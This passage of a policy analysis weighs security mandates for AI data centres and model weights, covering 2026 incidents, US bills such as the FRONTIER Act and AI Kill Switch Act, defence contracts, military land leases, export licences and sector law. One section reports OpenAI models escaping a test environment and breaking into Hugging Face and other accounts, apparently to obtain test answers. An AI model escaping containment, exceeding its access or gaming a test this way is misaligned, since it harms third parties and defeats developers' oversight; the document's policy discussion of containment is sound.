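If the losses are 600, early action is worthwhile even if engineers have to redo everything once, so someone who expects a theft of weights to be catastrophic needn't worry much about getting the design exactly right. Given the other numbers, waiting is better for anyone who thinks the chance of a crisis is below 20%.

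The example also assumes, optimistically, that early security always prevents the crisis. If it only halves the chance, and a crisis would still cost 500, early action costs 100 plus 15% of 500, or 175, which is more than waiting costs. With these numbers, early work has to cut the chance of a crisis by at least two-thirds to be worth its cost, even if none of it needs redoing. A cheap standard that stops only amateurs could easily fall short of that.

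Who bears the losses also matters. If a developer would bear only 50 of the 300, its own expected cost of waiting is 30% of 250, or 75. A mandate is useful here because the developer would sensibly wait, although early action would be cheaper for society as a whole.

### A standard held ready

A middle course is to write the standard now and pass a law that brings it into force when a named event occurs. Engineers could draft the standard without panic, and companies would know what to expect. The US grid's cybersecurity standards became binding in a somewhat similar way after the 2003 blackout, though not by design.

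How much this saves depends on which event triggers the mandate. Suppose that drafting the standard costs 5 in the example above. If the trigger is the crisis itself, companies still bear the retrofits and losses, and the total is 155. Now suppose that in two out of three cases a warning comes first, early enough for companies to retrofit and avoid the losses. The expected cost falls to 95 (60 for retrofits, 30 for the remaining losses and 5 for drafting), slightly less than the cost of acting at once. But a 10% chance of a false alarm, which would make companies retrofit unnecessarily, adds 20 and makes acting at once cheaper again.

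A confirmed theft of frontier weights would therefore be a poor trigger, because it comes too late and the owner may never notice the theft. A near miss, such as an intruder reaching the systems that hold the weights, would be better. An official test showing that a model has a specified dangerous ability would also work, and it doesn't depend on a break-in.

Companies would have a reason to hide a near miss if reporting it brought a costly standard into force. The law would have to punish concealment and give a named official the duty to declare that one has occurred. The British Bill would help with reporting because it covers incidents that "could have had" a significant impact as well as those that did.

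The standard would also need regular revision before it took effect, or companies would retrofit their sites to defend against attacks from several years earlier.

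## Whether the AI incidents of 2026 worked as triggers

Two incidents in 2026 could have led to a security mandate for AI compute. In March, drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By early December Congress had not passed a mandate in response to either, so neither incident has been a trigger yet. They did lead to letters, hearings and bills, although the most important bill was well advanced before the July incident became public.

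### The Gulf strikes

Drones damaged Amazon Web Services data centres and caused temporary outages, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reported at the end of April. Iran warned that other American technology companies could be next. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, attributes the drones to Iran and adds that Ukrainian drones have hit the Russian online retailer Wildberries.

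The federal government did little. The FBI contacted data-centre operators more often, and on 29 April experts told a House subcommittee that the government should do more to prevent such attacks. CISA had planned to study how a data-centre failure could spread to sectors such as health care, but a partial government shutdown, by then in its third month, had stopped the work. The Trump administration gave no sign of wanting new security requirements for data centres. Private companies reacted faster. Salute, which provides services to data centres, told Bloomberg Government of "an incredible uptick" in enquiries about security.

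The strikes were a poor basis for a security mandate. They happened abroad, and the attacker used military weapons. Brian Levine, a former federal prosecutor, pointed out that a data centre can do very little to protect itself from a bomb. The operator's best defence is the ability to move its customers' work to another site, which companies seldom practise. A rule requiring such drills would have been sensible, but it would keep services running without making model weights harder to steal.

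### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the main website on which developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack, and had reduced some of their safeguards for the test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, gives the dates. The models began to break out of the closed test environment around 9 July. Between 11 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, and announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. A week later it disclosed that the models had also broken into accounts on other companies' services.

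This is the first publicly known case in which an AI system chose an outside target and carried out a whole attack against its developer's intentions. Yet no federal law required OpenAI to report it. California, New York and Illinois have laws on AI incidents, but Covino and colleagues think this one probably fell below their reporting thresholds.

### Two bills on one day

Members of the House introduced two bills on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical means to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and let DHS order them to do so. It would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company that ignored a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers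 introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

Lieu, a Democrat, and his Republican co-sponsor Nathaniel Moran presented the bill as a response to the incident. Lieu also cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which the Commerce Department had restricted in June. Work on a bill this detailed probably began before 21 July, but recent events are still more likely to have prompted this bill than the other.

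It would do little against theft, because a kill switch doesn't work on a copy that somebody else controls. Companies would also have to preserve model weights as evidence after an incident, and someone has to guard every preserved copy.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is broader and deals more directly with model weights. It sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below.

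| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register |
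| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent in 36 months | Hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

The list of critical safety incidents starts with unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft. A developer would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. It could be fined up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues.

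The July incident shows why it matters when that clock starts. "Loss of control" of a model is on the same list, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the escape. But it found the evidence on 18 or 19 July, so its report would have been due on 21 or 22 July, about when it publicly disclosed the escape anyway. The nine or ten days before it found the evidence would not have counted toward the deadline. A thief who copies weights may go unnoticed for much longer, and a developer that monitors its systems badly would rarely find anything it had to report.

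The bill's security requirement is that a large developer's framework must explain how the company protects unpublished weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, and that the company must comply with its own framework. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for these frameworks and write the rules for licensing verification organisations. If the bill had become law on the day it was introduced, both sets of rules would have been due on 19 January 2027 and the first frameworks on 23 July 2027. The FRONTIER Act would therefore create a security mandate, but its strictness would depend on minimum requirements that nobody has written.

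The bill also has two gaps. A cloud company or landlord that trains no frontier model has no duties under it, even if the weights are on its premises. The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider better algorithms, but these let developers train dangerous models with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

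### A bill older than the incident

On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan had released a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group already thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), states that the sponsors developed the FRONTIER Act as part of that larger framework. Comparing the FRONTIER Act with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) supports this.

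| Provision | Draft of 2 June | Bill of 22 July |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| Theft of weights | Critical safety incident | Same |
| Loss of control of a model | Critical safety incident | Same |
| Model deceives its developer to escape monitoring | Not listed | Critical safety incident if it shows a much higher risk of catastrophe |
| Dangerous help with weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Adds cyber weapons |
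| Licensed verification organisations | Yes | Yes, for the very largest developers |
| Emergency orders against a model | No separate section | Commerce Department may suspend or restrict it |
| Security of data centres | A report | Nothing |

The printed text of the FRONTIER Act is timestamped 10:56 a.m. on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement. Its drafters can't have written the whole bill overnight, though they could have added a few words about deceptive models or cyber weapons. Even the additions have other likely explanations. Officials had been worrying about AI hacking since at least June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The new section on emergency orders would give the government a regular procedure for such interventions, with deadlines and a right of appeal. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*,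 it would also be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that supports the bill, attributed the improvements since June to "substantial engagement and feedback". Of the six sponsors quoted in the July press release, only Erin Houchin described the incident.

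So the July incident did not trigger the drafting of the FRONTIER Act. At most, it brought forward the bill's introduction and improved its chances. The energy bill that gave FERC its powers over the grid likewise predated the 2003 blackout. OpenAI, too, had been asking for federal legislation before its models escaped. It published its own blueprint on 2 June, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

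The June draft included a section on the security of model weights and data centres, but it provided only for a report, which Cybersecurity Dive described as a GAO audit of the measures that protect weights. The sponsors left this section out when they turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill. They didn't add it back, although OpenAI had disclosed the break-in two days before they introduced the bill.

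### Five months of letters

Members of Congress wrote to OpenAI several times. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked for a briefing, in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack while it was happening. On 10 August, another group of lawmakers asked for more information. In September, Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October, and mentioned plans for a Senate investigation.

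On 16 September, ten House members from both parties, including Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, asked House leaders to act on "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) links the letter to the attack on Hugging Face and to later warnings from AI researchers. The next day, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

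The best evidence that the incident has affected the content of legislation is an August proposal by Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, to add explicit rules on containment (the measures that keep a model inside its test environment) to the bill. He hoped that a committee would take up the bill in September (Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

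As of early December 2026, neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act is law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed it pending there in early September. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. In September Lieu was still asking for kill-switch provisions in federal legislation. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must start again. Democrats will control both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), which may help Trahan and Lieu, although both bills also have Republican sponsors.

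California moved faster, and its governor had signed two relevant laws by mid-September. One provides for the state to designate organisations to assess new frontier models, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors. Both laws concern who may examine AI companies, and neither requires better protection of model weights.

### What stayed voluntary and what lapsed

The White House kept to the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed about seven weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Officials finished the framework in August, late enough to take the incident into account, but didn't publish it. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that more than two dozen advocates asked for its publication and that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for it. The order ties the government's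 access to a model to that model's release, but the July incident happened during internal testing. Covino and colleagues want officials to clarify that the framework applies as soon as a company starts using a model internally.

Another proposal, still unresolved, would add AI to the 16 sectors that the government treats as critical infrastructure. The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation argued for this in a report on 20 August. The group defines the sector to include model weights, chips and data centres, and wants CISA to take the lead. Johnson attributes the renewed interest to both the Gulf strikes and escaped models. A designated sector gets free government help, such as threat intelligence and support after an attack. Designation alone would not oblige companies to do anything, and neither did Britain's designation of its data centres in 2024. It might still be a useful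 first step because it would settle which agency is responsible, but for the same reason it may take a long time. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, expects a turf war, and the space and cloud-computing industries have asked for the same status.

One of the government's few security mandates for data centres expired on 1 October 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023 had made the White House budget office set minimum requirements for federal agencies' data centres, including on cybersecurity and physical security. In November, GAO's *Federal Data Centers* found that none of the 21 agencies with data centres had fully met all five requirements. Only four had fully met the security requirement, and the other 17 had partly met it. GAO asked Congress to renew the law or replace it with one that reflects the growth of AI.

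Chemical plants lost their security mandate in much the same way in 2023, and assessments of defence contractors are also suspended. An incident that did not lead Congress to renew a modest law about the government's own buildings is unlikely, on its own, to lead to a strict one for private companies.

### Too mild, or too early to tell?

One explanation for the lack of a mandate is that the incidents were too mild or too abstract, unlike the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, which left drivers queuing for petrol. The Gulf outages were temporary and far away. The July attack hurt nobody physically and was over before the public knew about it, and its main victim was a technology company that most voters have never heard of.

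In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill. People familiar with the talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. If so, these senators responded more to a forecast than to an actual break-in, though the break-in may have made them more willing to listen.

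The other explanation is that Congress is on its usual timetable. Only four and a half months have passed since OpenAI's announcement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act came almost eight months after the events that prompted it, the Metcalf standard 19 months after and the grid law almost two years after. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate in September but expected no quick result.

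Of the four conditions that helped earlier crises lead to mandates, at least two are missing. No agency has clear power to set security requirements for private AI data centres in general, and no agreed standard exists for defending them against the most capable states. A third condition, visible harm, is only partly met. Industry resistance is harder to judge. OpenAI lobbied for mandatory national rules in September, but companies often support regulation in general and fight the details. Because no agency can act alone, a delay of a year or more would be normal even after a much worse incident.

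The timetable therefore explains the response to the July incident fairly well, but it works less well for the Gulf strikes. Nine months after the strikes, the closest thing to a legislative response is the June draft's request for a report on data-centre security, and there is no evidence that the strikes prompted that request.

Several kinds of evidence would help to decide between the two explanations:

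- **The updated FRONTIER Act.** If the full text contains containment rules that were in neither the June draft nor the July bill, the incident has at least changed what Congress is considering.
- **The next Congress.** Reintroduction and a committee vote in early 2027 would fit the usual timetable. If the bill has got nowhere by the summer of 2028, it will have had as long as the grid law needed, and slowness will no longer be a good excuse.
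- **Regulators that already have power.** EU authorities can already set security requirements for data centres under NIS2. If they respond to the incidents and Washington doesn't, the obstacle is probably legal power. If they do nothing either, the incidents were probably too mild.
- **A more harmful incident.** If one led to a binding rule within weeks, with no change in anyone's legal powers, mildness would turn out to have been the main problem.

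Most proposed security standards for AI compute are meant to prevent the theft of model weights, which happened in neither incident. A mandate modelled on the July incident would focus on containing a developer's own models, and one modelled on the Gulf strikes would focus on keeping services running. The first would overlap somewhat with protection against theft, because tight limits on what can leave a protected network would hinder a thief as well as an escaping model, and a model that can break out of a test environment might one day copy its own weights. But neither incident would lead a legislator to think of other routes to theft, such as bribed engineers or badly guarded backups.

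## Whom a mandate can reach: contracts, leases, export licences and sector law

A mandate reaches only the buyers and operators who would lose something by ignoring it, even if its wording covers others. FERC's grid standards reach the big utilities because violations carry penalties. No American agency has that kind of power over private AI data centres in general, but officials can attach security conditions to things companies want from the government, such as contracts, land and export licences. A law for the whole sector would also bind companies that seek none of these.

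### Government contracts

A government needs no special power to set conditions on what it buys. Congress relied on this in Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, which took effect on 18 December 2025. The section, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), directs the Secretary of Defense to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems that the Department of Defense acquires. The Secretary must also amend the DFARS, the Department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules, "or take other similar action", so that contractors have to follow the framework.

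The framework must cover disloyal or careless staff, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting. As far as feasible, it must draw on NIST's publications and extend the Department's existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks contractors' cybersecurity.

Whom the framework can reach depends on two definitions. "Covered" technology is an AI system acquired by the Department, together with every component involved in developing and deploying it. The listed examples include source code, model weights, training data, the methods and algorithms used to build the system, and the software used to test it. This definition is unusually broad and even covers the training techniques that RAND considers harder to protect than weights. Chips and buildings aren't listed, but the word "including" leaves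 room for them, and the framework has to cover physical security anyway.

A "covered entity" is anyone with a contract "or other agreement" with the Department under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered technology. An AI developer that sells a model to the Army is covered, and so is a cloud company that the Army pays to run it. The landlord who rents a hall to that cloud company and the firm that made the chips have no agreement with the Department, so it could reach them only through a flow-down. In *AI Supply Chain and Security*, the law firm Freshfields expects the new requirements to go deep into the supply chain, as CMMC's do, and to include companies that are new to defence work.

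The words "or other agreement" matter because ordinary purchasing rules don't cover certain prototype agreements, which the Department has used to buy frontier AI. Its June 2025 deal with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, was one of these. If officials amended only the DFARS, they could miss some of the companies Congress had in mind.

Congress also required the framework to give priority to the most capable AI systems, those likely to interest attackers most. The framework's strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence, for commanding forces and for weapons. No other American statute comes as close to requiring that a commercial model be defended against foreign intelligence services. However, the statute does not specify a level on RAND's scale, and "similar" could mean much or little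 protection. Where feasible, the Department should also design these extra requirements for all its software, with special provisions for highly capable AI.

Several clauses could limit these requirements. The requirements must be "narrowly tailored", as far as practicable, to the particular technology a contractor handles and what the contractor does with it, so a company that only stores a model could face lighter requirements than the one that trained it. The Secretary must consider costs as well as benefits, and must specifically weigh the cost of slowing AI development and deployment against the security gained. Weighing this is reasonable, but developers will be involved when officials do it, because the Secretary must also seek to work with industry on the framework.

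The biggest weakness is that Section 1513 sets no deadline. The Department has to include timelines in its own plan, and it had to give Congress a progress update within 180 days. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) gives the due date for the update as 16 June 2026 and points out that CMMC began with a defence law for fiscal year 2020 and took years to finish. It became final in autumn 2025, almost six years later. At the same pace, contractors would have to comply with the AI framework from about autumn 2031.

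There is no public sign of a framework or a DFARS amendment as of early December 2026, though the Department may have given Congress its update in private. The framework is supposed to extend CMMC, whose second phase had been due on 10 November. On 13 July the Pentagon suspended that phase and started a review meant to make compliance less burdensome, according to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. Contractors must still assess themselves under the first phase (SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026)).

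Section 1513 so far binds only the Secretary of Defense. A company can ignore it without consequence until the Department amends its contracts.

Congress did set deadlines elsewhere in the same defence law. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Department 180 days to adopt a policy for securing its own AI systems and until 31 August 2026 to report on the gaps. But it binds only the Department, not its suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two other relevant provisions. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states, but companies are not required to follow it. Section 1532 bans the Department from using AI from certain companies, including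 China's DeepSeek.

Crowell & Moring suggest that, because the Department buys so much, the defence requirements may help to establish de facto standards outside the national security sector. This could well happen with ordinary measures such as access controls, but it is less likely with expensive ones, because a bank that rents AI chips has little reason to pay for protection from a foreign army.

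In October, senators from both parties proposed a bill that would create reporting requirements for large AI defence contractors, along with voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Reports would be useful, but the bill would leave the harder task of requiring contractors to protect anything to Section 1513.

### Federal land and other support

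The armed forces may lease out land that they don't currently need. A company that builds there needs long-term permission from the government, which can put security conditions into the lease as it can into a contract. The purchasing rules don't apply to these leases, so a DFARS clause wouldn't bind a tenant automatically. A commercial data centre on an Army base could therefore hold the weights of a frontier model and fall outside Section 1513, as long as it handled no AI for the Department.

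In January 2025, President Biden tried to use the government's position as a landlord to set security conditions. IT Brew's *Executive order lets agencies lease sites for AI infrastructure* (2025) reported that his order let the Departments of Defense and Energy lease land for very large AI data centres. The order also envisaged conditions on cyber, physical and supply-chain security at those sites. President Trump revoked Biden's order in July 2025. His own order on data-centre permits kept the idea of leasing military land but dropped the detailed security conditions.

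The Army has gone ahead with leasing. It already plans data centres at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway in Utah (Federal News Network's *AI data centers*). In November 2026 it invited proposals for nine more bases, from Fort Bragg in North Carolina to Sierra Army Depot in California. The leases would run for 25 years with a possible extension, and proposals are due by 18 January 2027 (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). The Army would accept a power plant alone but will reject a data centre without one, so it evidently wants electricity most.

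Congress has paid more attention than the Army to the equipment inside the data centres. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee added an amendment by Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The amendment would bar companies on leased military land from installing or operating data-centre equipment that contains certain circuit boards, advanced chips and other parts that the Pentagon considers risky because of where they are made. The House passed the bill with this provision in July. *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components* (Quesada, 2026) quotes praise for the amendment from the trade association of American circuit-board makers, whose members would sell more boards if it became law.

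The Army objected almost at once. In early June, a senior official told reporters that restrictions on Chinese equipment would put investors off because American industry doesn't yet make some of the necessary parts (Bloomberg Law, *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push*, 2026). By late July, the Army was warning that the amendment endangered more than $1.3 billion of planned private investment, according to a Newsmax story reposted on a discussion site (BenLurkin, *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans*, 2026). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, made a similar complaint about restrictions in the separate defence spending bill, according to a second-hand account (Association of Defense Communities, *Congressional Restrictions Would Limit AI Development, Pentagon Claims*, 2026).

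As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not passed a final defence bill, so the amendment bound no one and might not be included in the final text.

The Army has an interest in attracting tenants, but its argument still deserves an answer. If a part is made only in China, a company can install it in a data centre on private land near the base, where the amendment doesn't apply. The same risky part is then still in the country, and the government has no lease through which to impose other requirements. Delaying the ban until other suppliers exist would avoid this, and so would a waiver like the one Congress allowed for research in its ban on DeepSeek.

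The amendment is also narrow because it covers only the origin of parts. Regulating that is sensible, since a hidden flaw in a circuit board could let an intruder past every other defence. But a tenant could comply fully by buying American boards and still leave its backups unguarded.

John Garamendi, a California Democrat, offered a broader amendment on leases. Before signing one for a commercial data centre, the Department would have to certify various matters to Congress, including the risk from foreign entities and from staff. It would also have to say whether it is considering a "kick out" clause, which would apply if the data centre became an unacceptable risk to national security or harmed the area's water or energy supply (House Armed Services Committee, *Amendment to H.R. 8800*, 2026). The committee rejected several amendments on data centres that month (Picon and Davidson, *House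 panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*, 2026). Three weeks later, House appropriators added a demand for scrutiny of data centres on bases to their own bill (Picon, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, 2026).

A clause like that is worth having because leases last so long. Before signing, a company can walk away and build elsewhere. Once it has spent a billion dollars on a building it can't move, the government has far more power over it, but only if the lease already says that security requirements may change. The Army could sign leases based on the January proposals years before the Section 1513 framework exists. If those leases don't require tenants to meet the framework once it appears, the Army may be stuck with the original terms until the 2050s.

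Tax benefits can carry conditions, as land leases can. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would generally deny the fast tax write-off for new equipment to AI data centres without a high environmental rating. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the bill would count a facility as an AI data centre if it had at least one GPU and used at least 20% of its space or capacity for AI. It doesn't specify which measure applies or how to calculate the share. Congress could make the same tax benefit depend on a security assessment. That would reach many companies that never deal with the Pentagon, because almost everyone who buys chips wants to deduct the cost quickly. It would matter less to a developer that expected no taxable profit for years.

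### Export licences

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad. It has required one for advanced AI chips going to China since 2022 and to the Gulf states since 2023. A licence can carry conditions, and a foreign buyer that breaks them risks losing its next shipment. This gives the Department lasting leverage over the buyer, because AI chips go out of date within a few years and the buyer needs new ones.

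Most of these conditions are meant to stop chips, or computing time on them, from reaching China's armed forces. Protecting weights is a different aim, but the two overlap in practice because an operator that knows who its customers are and who can enter its data halls is better placed to notice both theft and smuggling.

In the autumn of 2024 the Department created the data-centre validated end-user programme, which let approved data centres receive American chips without a separate licence for each shipment. To qualify, an operator had to describe its physical security, its cybersecurity and its customers, and accept visits from American officials. Companies highly value getting chips faster, so the programme gave them a reason to meet its security requirements.

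The Biden administration went much further in January 2025 with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to most of the world, with easier terms for 18 close allies. Large operators could get general approval to build abroad if they met detailed security conditions, including the US government's strictest baseline for cloud services that hold unclassified data. The rule also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It was probably the closest the United States has come to a security mandate for the private data centres that hold frontier models.

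The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the diffusion rule, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend friendly countries. Those objections mainly concerned the limits on how many chips a country could buy. A government could drop the limits and keep the security conditions, but the administration withdrew both.

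Bargaining over individual deals replaced the rule, at least in the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. It made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, but its announcement didn't give enough detail for outsiders to judge how strict they are. A negotiated condition can fit its site better than a general rule, but negotiators can trade it away for something else, such as investment in the United States, and other buyers can't prepare for it.

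Attacks in the Gulf also show the limits of placing conditions on the buyer. In March 2026, drone strikes directly hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026). No licence condition could have made those buildings safe, though the Department could refuse to license exports to sites within easy range of an enemy.

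The largest gap in export licensing is domestic. A company that installs the same chips in Ohio exports nothing and needs no licence, so an operator in Riyadh may face stricter security conditions than one in the United States that holds far more valuable model weights. Under the rules as they stood in 2025, a foreign customer could also generally avoid the licence requirement by renting chips in an American data centre and using them over the internet, since no chip was exported. WilmerHale advises data-centre developers to check who their tenants and cloud customers are and what they use the chips for. Such checks make it harder for a foreign buyer to hide behind a front company, but they don't set a security standard for the operator to meet.

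The June 2026 controls, which forced two Anthropic models out of public use, showed that export law can also restrict activity inside the United States when officials apply it to a model instead of a chip. If officials made a licence conditional on protecting the weights, the requirement would cover even developers who sell nothing to the government. This would be an odd use of export law, however, and a developer might avoid the requirement if it could reliably confine a model to users in the United States who need no licence.

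### Sector law

A sector law applies to everyone in a line of business, whether or not they want a contract, lease or licence from the government. The chemical-plant rules worked this way until 2023, and the EU's NIS2 directive already applies this way to companies that provide data-centre services. In the United States, Congress would have to pass a sector law for AI compute, using its power to regulate commerce between the states.

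Some federal rules already apply to data centres that have no federal contract, although none covers the whole sector. One example WilmerHale lists is review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign stakes in sensitive businesses and some property deals near military sites. Even a minority stake can trigger a review. The committee can require security measures as a condition of approval, but a data centre with only American owners has no reason to deal with it.

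The Justice Department's data security programme is closer to a true security mandate. It restricts deals that would give China and certain other countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. A company may go ahead with some of these deals, such as hiring a supplier linked to one of those countries, only if it meets CISA's security requirements. A data centre full of medical records may therefore have binding security duties, while one that holds only the weights of a frontier model may have none, even though a foreign state might want the weights more.

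King & Spalding describe two bills that Warner proposed in July 2026, with quite different thresholds. The Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, which also contains the tax provision, would require every data centre that draws at least 25 megawatts to report on its water, electricity and backup power, whether or not it handles AI work. A careless failure to report could bring a fine of up to $50,000 a day, and a deliberate one up to $100,000. The threshold is easy to check and hard to evade, but it is well above even the British bill's 1 megawatt, so it would miss more small sites.

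The Secure AI Act would determine coverage by capability instead. It would cover any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, on tasks that pose serious risks to national security or public safety. A board based at NIST would develop the tests. This approach would cover small developers with dangerous models, who would fall below the spending thresholds in the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers. However, a company might not know whether it is covered until late in training, when the weights have already been on its servers for months.

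Neither bill would require anyone to protect model weights. The Secure AI Act would make developers give the NSA access to each new frontier model at least 21 days before release, including the weights and the software needed to run them. This would create at least one more place from which the weights could leak, though the NSA would presumably guard them well. The NSA would send back non-binding advice. The data-centre bill would also create a security risk, because it would have the government publish details of each large site's backup power, including its capacity and the fuel stored on site. These details would be useful to neighbours but could also help a saboteur.

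The size of the penalty also affects a mandate's reach, because a very profitable company might pay the fine rather than comply. A developer that refused to give the NSA access would be fined at least $100,000 a day after a week's warning. At that minimum, refusing for a full year would cost $36.5 million. That is about 0.7% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year, the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

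King & Spalding thought in July that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before this Congress ended. The FRONTIER Act has more support but leaves out cloud companies and landlords. No bill before Congress would cover the whole chain.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Legal basis | Who is caught | Easiest escape | Loss for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract | Section 1513, once the Department amends its contracts | Firms that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Defense Department | Sell to other customers | The contract, and liability for false claims of compliance |
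| Federal land | The armed forces' power to lease land | Tenants on military bases | Build on private land | The lease, if its terms allow |
| Export licence | Export Control Reform Act | Foreign buyers of American chips, and American firms that build abroad | Keep the chips in the United States, or rent | Future chips |
| Sector law | A new act of Congress | Every operator or developer above a threshold | Stay below the threshold, or move abroad | Fines or an order to stop |

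Officials could also use some routes more quickly than others. The Army could put security terms into its next lease without asking Congress, and the Commerce Department could add them to its next export licence. The Defense Department already has its instructions from Congress and lacks only a deadline. A sector law would reach the most widely but is likely to be the slowest route, because it has to pass both chambers first, which took almost two years after the 2003 blackout.

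Three kinds of company test these differences.

| Company | Contract | Lease | Export licence | Sector law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with no government customers | Escapes | Caught only through a site on federal land | Caught if its chips go abroad or its models need a licence | Caught |
| Cloud company with a defence model beside commercial ones | Caught, but perhaps only for the defence model | Caught only at sites on federal land | Caught only for sites abroad | Caught for the whole site |
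| Firm that gives up the contract to avoid the rule | Escapes | Loses its building | Must find other chips | Caught |

#### A developer with no government customers

Section 1513 doesn't apply to a start-up that trains a frontier model in Texas with rented American chips and sells access only to businesses. If the start-up's cloud company also works for the Pentagon, the start-up may benefit from some of the security for that work, for example because the same guards patrol the whole building. But nobody has promised the start-up this protection, and the cloud company can withdraw it by moving the defence work to another hall.

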